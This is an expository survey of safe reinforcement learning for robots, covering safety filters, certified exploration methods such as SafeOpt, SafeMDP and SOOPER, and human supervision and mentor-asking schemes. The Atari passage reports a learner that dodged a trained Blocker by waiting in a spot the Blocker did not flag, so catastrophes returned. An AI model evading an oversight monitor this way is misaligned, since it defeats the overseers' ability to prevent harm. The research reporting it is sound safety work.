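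A simpler check uses a *fallback policy*, a cautious policy the designer trusts to bring the robot to safety. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy and permits the action if the robot ends up in a safe state. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated car that had to stay inside a square and, in one of two tasks, avoid pillars. Coming to a stop counted as safe. The car had no violations in five training runs on each task.

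A neural network that estimated directly whether an action was safe allowed some violations, although fewer than an unfiltered learner or CPO, which limits the estimated cost of each policy update. Software can compute the safe set exactly only for systems with up to about six continuous state variables, and the car's observations had more than 40. The simulated check avoids this computation but needs a simulator that predicts the robot's movements correctly.

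### Movements that cannot cross the limit

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues returned to the idea of giving the learner only safe actions, this time for robot arms with continuous movements. Their method, ATACOM, needs neither a fallback policy nor an optimisation at every step.

The designer writes each safety limit as k(s) ≤ 0 and adds a *slack variable* μ, which is never negative, to turn it into an equation:

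k(s) + μ = 0

Suppose a robot's hand must not move past a wall 1 metre away. If x is the hand's position in metres, then x − 1 + μ = 0, where the slack μ is the distance left to the wall. The combinations of state and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface called the *constraint manifold*. Here it is a straight line, because each centimetre the hand moves forward reduces the slack by a centimetre.

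The learner's actions are movements along this surface, and ATACOM uses the known dynamics of the arm to convert them into motor commands. As the hand nears the wall, the slack shrinks and the same action moves the hand less. The learner can therefore choose actions at random without the hand passing the wall. Since there is no unsafe action to replace, the method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

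Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM on robot air hockey, in which an arm strikes a puck towards the opponent's goal. The game is fast and involves repeated contact, and a bad movement can damage the robot or its surroundings. Earlier work with ATACOM had only run policies on real robots after training them elsewhere. Here, the physical robot safely continued to improve its policy while playing.

ATACOM requires a model of the arm and limits that the designer can write as smooth functions. Liu and colleagues proved that bounded disturbances cause only bounded violations, so an unexpected push may carry the hand past the limit, but not arbitrarily far.

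### Whether the learner comes to depend on the filter

Critics object that a robot protected in this way may never learn to be safe. After ten pushes, the cart has to brake or it will fall. If the filter replaces both pushing and coasting with braking, proposing any of the three actions has the same result, so the learner comes to value them equally. If someone then switches the filter off and the learner breaks the tie at random, the cart falls two times in three.

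Alshiekh and colleagues considered two ways to score a replaced action. The learner can credit its proposal with the reward the safe action earned, which leads to this indifference. Or it can receive a penalty for the unsafe proposal, which teaches it to avoid the action without carrying it out. They warned that a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on either way. For algorithms that can learn from actions they did not choose, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe a further option, in which the learner records the safe action as if an expert had demonstrated it.

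Yang, Werner and colleagues measured the dependence in a simulated navigation task with 1,000 random layouts. Their penalty grew with the size of the filter's correction and with how far the proposed action violated the barrier condition. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
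| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the robot trained with only the filter did worse than a robot that had never had one. Adding the penalty removed most of its dependence on the filter. The penalty alone produced almost the same success rate without a filter, so the filter mainly served to prevent collisions during training. Training with the filter helped somewhat more when the researchers added random disturbances to the movement. Success without a filter was then 91.7% for the robot trained with both and 87.6% for the one trained with the penalty alone.

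The size of the penalty also affects how well the policy performs without the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried several weights on the simulated drone, whose best possible score was 250. With a weight of 1, the drone scored 214 with the filter and 31 without it. With a weight of 10, it scored 211 either way. But every policy they tested, including those with the heaviest penalties, still broke the limits once the filter was off, so a good score doesn't show that it is safe to remove the filter.

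Many researchers reply that there is no reason to remove the filter. Oh and colleagues proved that a filter need not reduce the performance a learner can eventually reach, provided it stays on. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action could take the robot out of the largest possible safe set. Such a filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available to the learner. Everything the robot does with the filter on is also safe, so it cannot score higher than that policy. The learner can treat the filter as part of the environment, and any algorithm that would normally converge still does. The theorem also requires that the robot start in the safe set and that neither the filter nor the rest of the environment change over time.

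The filter should also be used during training. A policy trained without one may keep pushing against a limit while the filter pushes it back, which engineers call *chattering*. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added their filter to a drone trained without a filter or a penalty, its score fell from 222 to 200. Two recent methods therefore use the same filter during and after training. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the policy trains with the filter's corrections and learns strategies that avoid unnecessary ones. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward and evaluates the policy and the filter as a pair.

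Keeping the filter after training is not always practical. A humanoid robot has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own position, which make a filter hard to run on board. Yang, Werner and colleagues trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation, using the filter and the penalty, and then ran them on the robot without the filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed steps 30 centimetres high. These trials show that a policy can retain much of what the filter enforced, but they give no failure rate for the humanoid. In the navigation task, policies trained with both the filter and the penalty had a failure rate of 7.3% when run without the filter and 1.0% when run with it.

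## The view that a robot should explore only where data show it can stay safe

A shield or a barrier function works only if someone can describe the hazards before the robot moves, and nobody can do that for a rover on unmapped ground. Supporters of certification from data argue that the robot can locate the hazards from measurements it takes at a safe distance. The robot starts in a small region its owner knows is safe and goes further only when the data show that the next area is safe too.

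Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this kind of exploration to how a novice learns to fly a model helicopter. The pilot lifts it barely off the ground and puts it back down several times, keeping it low enough to land safely if shut off. The pilot learns more about the controls from each hop, so the next can go a little higher.

The approach depends on similar states carrying similar risks. If the ground could drop away anywhere without warning, the robot could learn nothing about the next place from measurements in this one. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause point out in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) that safe exploration would then be impossible, and that the robot must also start somewhere safe.

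### Being able to return

Most exploration algorithms assume that a robot can eventually get from any state to any other, so that it can undo every mistake. A crashed helicopter can't. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow a robot to explore only in ways that leave it able to come back. They imagine that the owner may recall the robot at any step, and they require

P(the robot gets back to where it started after the recall) ≥ q

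where the owner chooses q. The probability covers both chance in the robot's movements and uncertainty about the terrain.

A robot can be in danger even when a safe way back exists. Suppose it has entered a room with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and its data don't show which is which. Every map that fits the data has a safe route home, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

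Planning with an average of the possible maps is also unsafe. For example, a robot might be able to climb a ledge every time on half of the maps and never on the other half. On the average map, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get up eventually, but on the real map it may be stuck permanently.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy meets their requirement is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can check quickly. It plans with the average map but subtracts a penalty from the estimated chance of return for every move whose outcome is uncertain.

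The method was tested in a grid world where each square has a height from 1 to 5. The robot can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. A standard explorer, which favored moves that reveal many new squares, soon dropped into places it could not leave. The safe explorer put off such moves until it had seen a way back.

In one layout, the way back depended on a single unseen square, which would block the robot at only one of its five possible heights, so the move was 80% safe. The robot stayed away when q was 1, although it had more to discover on that side, and went when q was low enough. Under the stricter condition, the 20% risk counted as 40%, so the robot would refuse some moves that its owner would accept.

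In randomly generated grids, the safe explorer uncovered more of the map than the standard one because it didn't get trapped. The same happened in a simulation of a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The table shows how much each explorer reduced uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
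| 70% | 35,975 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 98% | 7,680 |

The explorer with no safety requirement quickly got stuck in a crater. An explorer that required a 98% chance of return on the average map did just as badly. No safe exploration was possible when the required chance was 100%, because some uncertainty always remained.

The robot replans after every step, and the 98% applies to each plan, not to the whole expedition, so the owner can't work out the total risk from q.

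### Certifying one setting from another

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) studies a simpler problem, in which each trial has no effect on the next. For example, an engineer might be tuning a controller, or a doctor might be choosing a pattern of electrical stimulation for a patient. Each setting x has an unknown value f(x), and no trial may use a setting whose value is below a threshold h. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from at least one setting known to be safe.

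SafeOpt estimates f with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that treats the unknown function as a random smooth curve. After some noisy measurements, the model gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting, including those nobody has tried. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. This gives a range that should contain the true value:

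μ(x) − √β · σ(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ μ(x) + √β · σ(x)

where β sets how cautious the range is. Let l(x) be its lower end. SafeOpt also needs a *smoothness constant* L, the most that f can change when the setting changes by one unit. A new setting x′ counts as safe if some setting x that is already in the safe set satisfies

l(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h

Suppose the cart approaches the edge of its table at 1 metre per second, and its owner wants to find out how late it can brake. The setting x is the distance from the edge, in centimetres, at which braking starts, and f(x) is the distance left when the cart stops. The owner wants at least 5 centimetres to spare, so h is 5. The cart needs 25 centimetres to stop, but the owner knows only that braking at 60 is safe and that moving the braking point by 1 centimetre moves the stopping point by at most 2, so L is 2.

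After a few trials at 60, the mean is 35 with a standard deviation of 3. With √β at 2, the lower end of the range is 35 − 2 × 3 = 29. That is 24 above the threshold, so the owner can move the braking point by 24/2 = 12 centimetres, to 48. The table shows the next steps, assuming the standard deviation stays at 3.

| Braking point tried | Mean distance left | Lower end of range | Latest safe braking point |
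|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 29 | 48 |
| 48 | 23 | 17 | 42 |
| 42 | 17 | 11 | 39 |
| 39 | 14 | 8 | 37.5 |

Each step is half the last, so the braking point approaches 36 centimetres without passing it. If more trials cut the standard deviation to 1.5, the limit moves to 33. It can never fall below 30, where the cart would stop exactly 5 centimetres from the edge. But if the owner had wrongly set L to 0.5, the calculation in the first row would have allowed braking at 12 centimetres, and the cart would have fallen.

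SafeOpt chooses its next trial from the safe settings that might be the best and those that could enlarge the safe set if their values turned out to be at the top of their ranges. It tries the one with the widest range. Sui and colleagues compared it with a version that looked only for high values within the safe set. That version sometimes got stuck on an inferior setting because it never tried the poor settings at the boundary that would have expanded the safe set to include better ones.

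SafeOpt has been proved, with high probability, never to try an unsafe setting and, after a finite number of trials, to come close to the best setting it can reach safely. It may not reach the best setting overall, because small safe steps cannot cross a wide band of dangerous settings between that setting and the starting point.

In tests on film ratings and on data from rats with spinal injuries, SafeOpt very rarely chose anything below the threshold, while a similar algorithm without the safety rule soon did. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used SafeOpt to tune the controllers of flying robots. These methods work well for controllers with a few adjustable numbers, but a neural network has thousands or millions of them.

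### Safe, reachable and returnable

A rover's next position depends on where it is now, so knowing that a place is safe isn't enough. It also has to get there and back. Turchetta and colleagues extended SafeOpt to this case with an algorithm called SafeMDP, which adds a state to the region the robot may visit only if it passes three tests:

- The state is above the safety threshold, given the data and the smoothness constant.
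- The robot can reach it in one move from the region it may already visit.
- The robot can get back to that region through states that are also above the threshold.

The algorithm then picks the most uncertain state that could enlarge the region, sends the robot there by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the robot explores everything it can safely reach and never violates the safety constraint. They assume that the robot's movements are known and involve no chance, so the only unknown is which of them are safe.

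They tested SafeMDP on a 120-by-70-metre map of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 degrees, a rise of about 47 centimetres per metre. The area contained a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave.

SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds and kept out of the crater. A rover that checked slopes but not return routes soon got stuck. Random exploration, which resembles epsilon-greedy, eventually tried a slope that was too steep. A version that met every safety requirement but didn't look for states that would enlarge the safe region covered only a small part of the area.

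These results come from a less cautious algorithm than the one in the proof. Both SafeOpt and SafeMDP use the theoretical value

β = 2B + 300 · γₜ · log³(t/δ)

where B limits how irregular the function can be, δ is the allowed chance of failure, t counts the measurements and γₜ is the most information that t measurements can provide. Even with B at zero and γₜ at only 1, a δ of 0.05 and ten measurements give a β of about 45,000. The range would then extend more than 200 standard deviations each way, and the rover would hardly move. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations by their formula. This choice aims for safety in each round and not over the whole run. They also had to tune the model to get both safety and good coverage.

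### Learning how the robot moves

Most robots don't move exactly as predicted, so the next step was to learn how they move. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines a state as safe if the current policy can always bring the robot from it to a resting point. The set of these states is the policy's *region of attraction*.

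To find it, they use a *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. For a pendulum, its energy is often a good choice. If

v(next state) < v(present state)

holds for every state where v is at most c, apart from the resting point itself, the robot can't leave that set and will eventually come to rest. It is like a ball in a bowl that loses height at every step. Since the next state is uncertain, the algorithm applies the test to the highest value of v that the data allow. It tries the most uncertain actions that keep the robot in the bowl, updates its model of the motion, improves the policy and looks for a larger c.

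In the experiment, a simulated pendulum had to balance upright with a motor too weak to recover from a large tilt. The first policy came from a model with the wrong mass and no friction, and it worked only near the upright position. After 50 measurements, the safe region was much larger, the controller performed much better, and the pendulum had never fallen.

The algorithm checks v at points on a grid, which is practical for a pendulum described by an angle and a speed. With 100 values for each, the grid has 10,000 points. A seven-joint arm has seven angles and seven speeds, so its grid would have 10²⁸ points. Wendl and colleagues note that the method also relies on manually resetting the robot at every time step.

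*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) avoids the grid by certifying whole policies. Its algorithm learns a model of the motion and keeps every version that fits the data. It may run a policy only if the expected cost stays within the budget under the worst of these versions. For a fixed number of episodes, it runs the allowed policies that pass through the most uncertain states, regardless of reward. More policies qualify as the model improves, and after these episodes the algorithm maximises reward among them.

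The ActSafe paper proves that, with high probability, every episode's policy stays within the safety-cost budget and the final policy is close to the best the method can reach. With a Gaussian process as the model, ActSafe incurred no safety cost on two small simulated tasks. Without the worst-case test, it incurred some safety cost but reached a higher reward.

On tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks. They considered it impractical to keep a robot safe with a new network, whose weights are random, so they allowed a warm-up of 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the data, in which unsafe behaviour carried no penalty. After that, ActSafe exceeded its limits much less than the methods they compared it with. On a real robot, somebody would have to supervise the warm-up.

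### SOOPER: a prior policy as guide and safeguard

An owner who already has a cautious policy can do without such a warm-up. Wendl and colleagues designed SOOPER for this case. The cautious policy, which they call the *prior policy*, might come from a simulator or from recorded data. The learner starts from it when learning the task and falls back on it when its own action might exceed the budget.

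At each step, the learner proposes an action, and SOOPER adds up the cost so far and a pessimistic forecast of what would follow if the robot took this action and then switched to the fallback policy. The robot may take the action if

cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

where t is the number of steps taken, γ the discount factor and d the budget. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

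The forecast Q comes from a learned model of the robot's motion. It is the expected discounted sum, over the remaining steps, of

predicted cost + λ · model uncertainty

with λ setting the degree of pessimism. The algorithm doesn't have to search for the worst model that fits the data, because the extra term covers the difference.

Suppose a car with a budget of 5 has already incurred a cost of 2 and proposes to pass close to an obstacle. The model predicts that the fallback policy would incur a further cost of 1 from there. Early in training, uncertainty adds 2.5, bringing the total to 5.5, which is over budget, so the fallback policy takes over. After the car has driven more, uncertainty adds only 1, so the total is 4 and the car may go ahead.

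The safety guarantee holds because, whenever an action passes the test, the fallback policy can take over at the next step and still finish the episode within the budget, on average. It takes over if the next action fails the test. Wendl and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof relies on the fallback policy keeping control until the episode ends once it takes over.

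The limit applies to expected cost, as in any constrained Markov decision process, so a single episode can still exceed it. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of reaching particular states to future work.

### Practising in the learned model

The learner improves its policy mostly in episodes simulated with the learned model, where it can try unsafe actions without harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the switching rule would switch to the fallback policy. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback policy would have earned from that point.

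Suppose the car can take a tight line that earns a reward of 3 before the hand-over, after which the fallback policy would earn another 4. A wider line earns 9 and never triggers a hand-over. The learner picks the wider line, since 9 is more than 7. If the wider line earned only 6, the learner would do better to take the tight line and let the fallback policy finish. The learner has no separate limit in these episodes, so any standard reinforcement learning method can train it, without the adjustable multiplier of the Lagrangian methods.

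SAILR, which Wagener, Boots and Cheng proposed in 2021, also ends training episodes when a backup policy steps in. But its designer has to choose the reward for these endings by hand, and a bad choice could make the learner avoid the backup policy too much or too little.

SOOPER also pays the learner a bonus for visiting uncertain states:

reward + (λ₁ + λ₂) · model uncertainty

Here λ₁ encourages the learner to seek better ways to do the task, and λ₂ encourages it to gather data that will enlarge the set of safe policies. When the real robot visits states that provide such data, its model improves, the pessimistic forecasts fall and the fallback policy takes over less often. SOOPER works on the task from the start, whereas ActSafe pursues the two aims in separate phases, so its robot may do the task very badly until the first phase ends.

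Wendl and colleagues measure what learning costs by the *cumulative regret*, the total reward lost over N episodes compared with the best safe policy:

R(N) = sum over all episodes of [return of the best safe policy − return of the policy used]

They proved that it grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) · √N

apart from constant factors, where Γ is the most information that the robot's data can provide about its motion. If Γ stayed constant, the regret would grow only with the square root of N, as it does for DOPE. In fact Γ grows with N. If it grew as fast as the seventh root of N, the bound would grow in proportion to N and would no longer show that the robot improves. The result is therefore useful for motion that is smooth enough to learn from little data. SAILR's guarantee covers only the final policy, and it holds only if the backup policy steps in less and less often. Wendl and colleagues point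 out that its designers gave no conditions that would ensure this.

### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first trained prior policies in simulators with the wrong physics, then let SOOPER continue training in simulators with the correct physics. The five tasks included swinging up a pole on a cart, walking as a humanoid and driving a race car. The race car's first simulator ignored the forces between the tyres and the ground.

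The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR and with two methods for constrained problems that don't guarantee safety during learning. These were CRPO and a primal-dual method, which adjusts a penalty as the Lagrangian methods do. All four started from the same prior policies. Only SOOPER kept its average cost within the limit throughout training on every task. On each task, it earned at least as much reward as any other method that met the limit. Each average covered 128 runs, so it doesn't show how far the worst single run went over the limit.

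Another experiment tested the prior policy's two roles separately, as a fallback and as the learner's starting point. A simulated robot that had learned to reach a goal had to learn to reach one half as wide, which takes more exploration. SOOPER did this well and stayed within the limit. When the researchers used the prior policy only as a fallback and made the learner start from scratch, it failed to master the task in 200 episodes. They also started the learner from the prior policy but used SAILR with a backup policy that only braked, which can prevent an accident but doesn't move the robot toward the goal. The robot stayed safe but learned more slowly than with SOOPER.

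The researchers also tested letting simulated episodes continue after the hand-over point. The learner then got no signal that it had triggered the fallback policy, and costs stayed high on the pole and race car tasks. When episodes ended at the hand-over, as they normally did, hand-overs became rarer during training. In another test, raising λ made the robot keep to its limit more reliably but reduced its performance.

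The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car with a controller running at 60 steps per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and there were delays in both its motors and the cameras that tracked it. Its prior policy came from a simple physics simulator. The penalty for hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch was penalised much less than a crash at speed. There was also a penalty for leaving the track area.

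Wendl and colleagues trained the car five times, each with a different random seed. By the end of training, the car earned roughly twice as much reward as the prior policy, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. They then ran another five seeds with a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved while staying within the limit.

This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because the car learned on real ground with real delays. But it faced only three fixed obstacles, and a collision did little lasting damage. A budget that allows some contact with tyres would be unacceptable around people.

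### What the guarantee assumes

SOOPER's safety theorem depends on several things that the owner has to supply or accept:

- **A safe prior policy.** It must stay within the budget under every model of the robot's motion that fits what the owner knows at the start. A policy from a simulator qualifies only if the owner can say how wrong the simulator might be.
- **Calibrated uncertainty.** The robot's true motion must lie within the model's stated margin of error for every state and action, in all episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ. The theory provides this for Gaussian processes. In the experiments, SOOPER trained several neural networks and used their disagreement as the uncertainty, which worked well but carries no such guarantee.
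- **Known smoothness.** The owner must know how quickly the motion, reward and cost can change from one state to the next. The theory also assumes that random disturbances follow a normal distribution. In simulation, SOOPER remained safe when the researchers added a different kind of noise, of up to 0.25 on an action scale from −1 to 1.
- **Resets.** Each episode ends and the robot returns to a starting state. Somebody can carry a small race car back to the start, but a rover on Mars has to drive there. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem, while Moldovan and Abbeel and SafeMDP make the journey back part of the safety requirement.

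## The view that a person should watch, step in or be asked

Budgets, filters and certificates all need someone to define harm in advance. A person beside the robot can also recognise a danger nobody wrote down, such as a cable under the cart's wheels or a child reaching across the table. Supporters of human supervision therefore accept some random exploration, as long as someone is there to prevent damage.

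The gripper shows how reliable that person has to be. If a watcher stops a share q of the hazardous random actions, the chance of a violation at each exposed step is

p = δe · h · (1 − q)

With δe = 0.05 and h = 1/4, a watcher who stops 99 in 100 hazardous actions cuts the risk of at least one occurring over 100 exposed steps from 72% to 1.2%. Over 1,000 exposed steps, the risk with the same watcher is still 12%.

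Watching is only one way to help. A person can also mark safe limits before the robot starts, or answer when the robot asks.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee a learner playing three Atari games. The person watched every frame for about 4.5 hours and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one, and the learner received a penalty for proposing it. A neural network called the Blocker, trained on the person's decisions, then took over for another 12 to 24 hours.

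The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe in each game. Learners without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes per game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | the paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | none |
| Space Invaders | the player shoots its own barriers | none |
| Road Runner | the player loses a life on Level 1 | deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

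Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment makes the player repeat Level 1, where it can earn more points than on Level 2. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the learner began waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen instead, a position the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. The death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

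With the Blocker removed and only large penalties to deter it, the learner never completely stopped causing catastrophes in Pong, because it kept forgetting how bad they were. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

The time a person must spend is

time = seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

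In Pong, the human spent 0.8 seconds on each frame and the learner attempted a catastrophe about every 166 frames, so collecting 120 examples took about 4.4 hours. Attempts were this frequent because the learner was untrained. A learner that already avoided most catastrophes would attempt one about every 100,000 frames, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to more complex environments unless it needed much less human time.

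### Correcting a robot arm

Supervision is more practical when the learner needs hours of experience instead of millions of frames. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator corrects a real robot arm while it learns. The learner starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. When the arm gets stuck or heads for a state it cannot recover from, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse and then hands back control.

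The system stores the corrections twice, once with the demonstrations and once with the robot's own experience. Each training batch draws half its data from each store, so corrections get extra weight. Unlike an imitator, the learner also receives a reward for completing the task, so it can improve on what the operator did.

The tasks included inserting memory into a motherboard, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Most took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took six. The trained policies succeeded in all 100 trials of every individual task and were on average 1.8 times as fast as imitation policies, whose success rate averaged 49.7%. A perfect score in 100 trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

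The operator's corrections accounted for much of the learner's success. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the learner succeeded in 48% of trials at inserting memory and never assembled a car dashboard, compared with 100% on both tasks when it received corrections. The share of time steps under the operator's control fell to zero as training went on.

Luo and colleagues measured success, speed and interventions, so their evidence on safety is less direct. The assembled computer booted up, which suggests that training had not damaged its delicate parts. The arm's low-level controller also helped. The designers made it safe enough for the learner to try random actions, so the operator did not have to catch every excessive push.

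### Marking the room for error in advance

An operator who knows where the robot needs precision can mark those places once and then leave. *Self-Augmented Robot Trajectory* (Oh, Murooka and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SART that is built around this idea. The operator demonstrates the task once and draws spheres around key points of the path on a 3D image of the scene. The spheres can be large in open space but have to be small beside a narrow hole.

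The robot then varies the demonstration by itself:

1. It picks a random point on the surface of a sphere and a random change in the hand's orientation, which can be larger in a larger sphere.
2. It finds the first point where the demonstrated path leaves the sphere.
3. It moves in a straight line from there to the random point and records the movement.
4. It reverses the recording and joins it to the rest of the demonstration, which gives a new example of how to get back on course.

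A straight line between two points in a sphere stays inside it, and the path's exit point is only just outside. The hand therefore hardly leaves the space the person marked as free.

An imitation policy trained on these examples succeeded in 82% of test runs across four simulated and two real tasks, while a policy trained on the same number of human demonstrations succeeded in 36%. On the real robot, SART scored 80% at placing a bottle in a cup and 93% at closing a lid, compared with 67% and 60%. A rival method that used a 2-centimetre radius everywhere averaged 16%, partly because its spheres were too small in open space and its examples included backward movements that made the policy stall.

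For the real tasks, the time a person had to spend fell from 11.5 minutes to less than one. Random exploration is acceptable here because the person has already ruled out the places where it could do harm. But SART covers only movements without contact, so a robot could not use it to explore how hard to press on a countertop. The spheres also limit only where the robot's hand goes, so the person has to judge whether the elbow and anything in the gripper will stay clear.

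### Asking a mentor

An agent can need even less supervision if it can tell when it needs help. Suppose it faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and it has no evidence of which is which. An agent that tries everything will eventually take the wrong one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that shows the agent what it would do, can solve it.

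Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that decides for itself when to ask:

1. It keeps a collection of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each after every observation.
2. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, for example 95%.
3. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these models.
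4. It lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor seems likely to earn clearly more than this worst-case reward, or if the worst-case reward is zero whatever the agent does.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a coin, and one gives twice the reward, the agent learns to favour that one.

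Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the cart leaving the table:

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

Here w is the initial probability of a model that matches the real world until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. Until E happens, every observation fits this model as well as it fits the true one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps this model among those it considers, and avoids E or asks the mentor. The designers don't have to describe E or even know that it is a danger.

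The guarantee requires extreme caution. If w is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 for a 99% guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and it does not rule out the mentor causing E. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the agent will need help, and no computer could carry out the calculation in general.

### How many questions are enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the collection of world models with a measure of similarity between situations. At each step, the agent's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of survival. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

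Their first result is that, in general, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't use an answer about one section to work out the correct action in another.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections and two actions, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplained, and a guess there is wrong half the time, which makes about 450,000 mistakes. In the construction used for the proof, each mistake can carry an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

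The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless. The agent keeps a score for each candidate policy and usually follows one with a good score. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and uses the answers to update the scores. It also asks whenever the mentor has never shown the proposed action in a similar situation. The scores keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps each one small, so both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero.

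The similarity check relies on an assumption called *local generalisation*:

|safety of the mentor's action here − safety here of the mentor's action there| ≤ L × distance between here and there

For the cart, where an action either leads to a fall or doesn't, this means the mentor must keep a margin. If L is 5, the mentor must never push when the cart's state is less than 0.2 away from one where pushing is fatal and the mentor would brake safely. A mentor who brakes at the last moment never falls but still breaks the assumption.

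The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of variables that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with n variables and T steps, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question is T^(−1/(4n+2)) and the regret is T^(−1/(2n+1)). The table gives both for a million steps.

| System | Variables | Steps with a question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 2 | 25% | 0.06 |
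| Competition helicopter | 12 | 76% | 0.58 |

These figures show only how the formulas scale, but the trend is discouraging. Training would have to last about a million billion times as long for the helicopter to ask half as often.

A useful robot must also do its job while avoiding catastrophe, since a cart that never moves is safe but useless. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to reward in worlds where mistakes can be permanent and nobody resets the agent. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier work judged an agent only from its current state onward, so an agent that had already entered Hell counted as successful. Under the stricter comparison, the average loss per step and how often the agent asks for help still approach zero, given similar assumptions.

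### What a watcher can miss

Saunders and colleagues could slow the games down while a person was watching, but a physical cart keeps rolling. Suppose its watcher needs 0.8 seconds to notice a problem and press the brake, the average time the person took to judge a frame of Pong. If the cart pushes forward at every step, the brakes must come on no later than one second into the run, after the tenth push, so the watcher has to start reacting after the second push. The cart is then moving at 0.4 metres per second with 1.96 metres of table ahead, and it could stop within 4 centimetres.

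Nothing is wrong at that moment, because the fastest successful run also starts with nine pushes and is identical to the fatal one until the tenth step. Even a watcher who reacted in 0.1 seconds, the shortest time that Saunders and colleagues consider possible, would have to decide before the two runs differed. To be sure of preventing the fall, the watcher has to interrupt the fastest successful run too.

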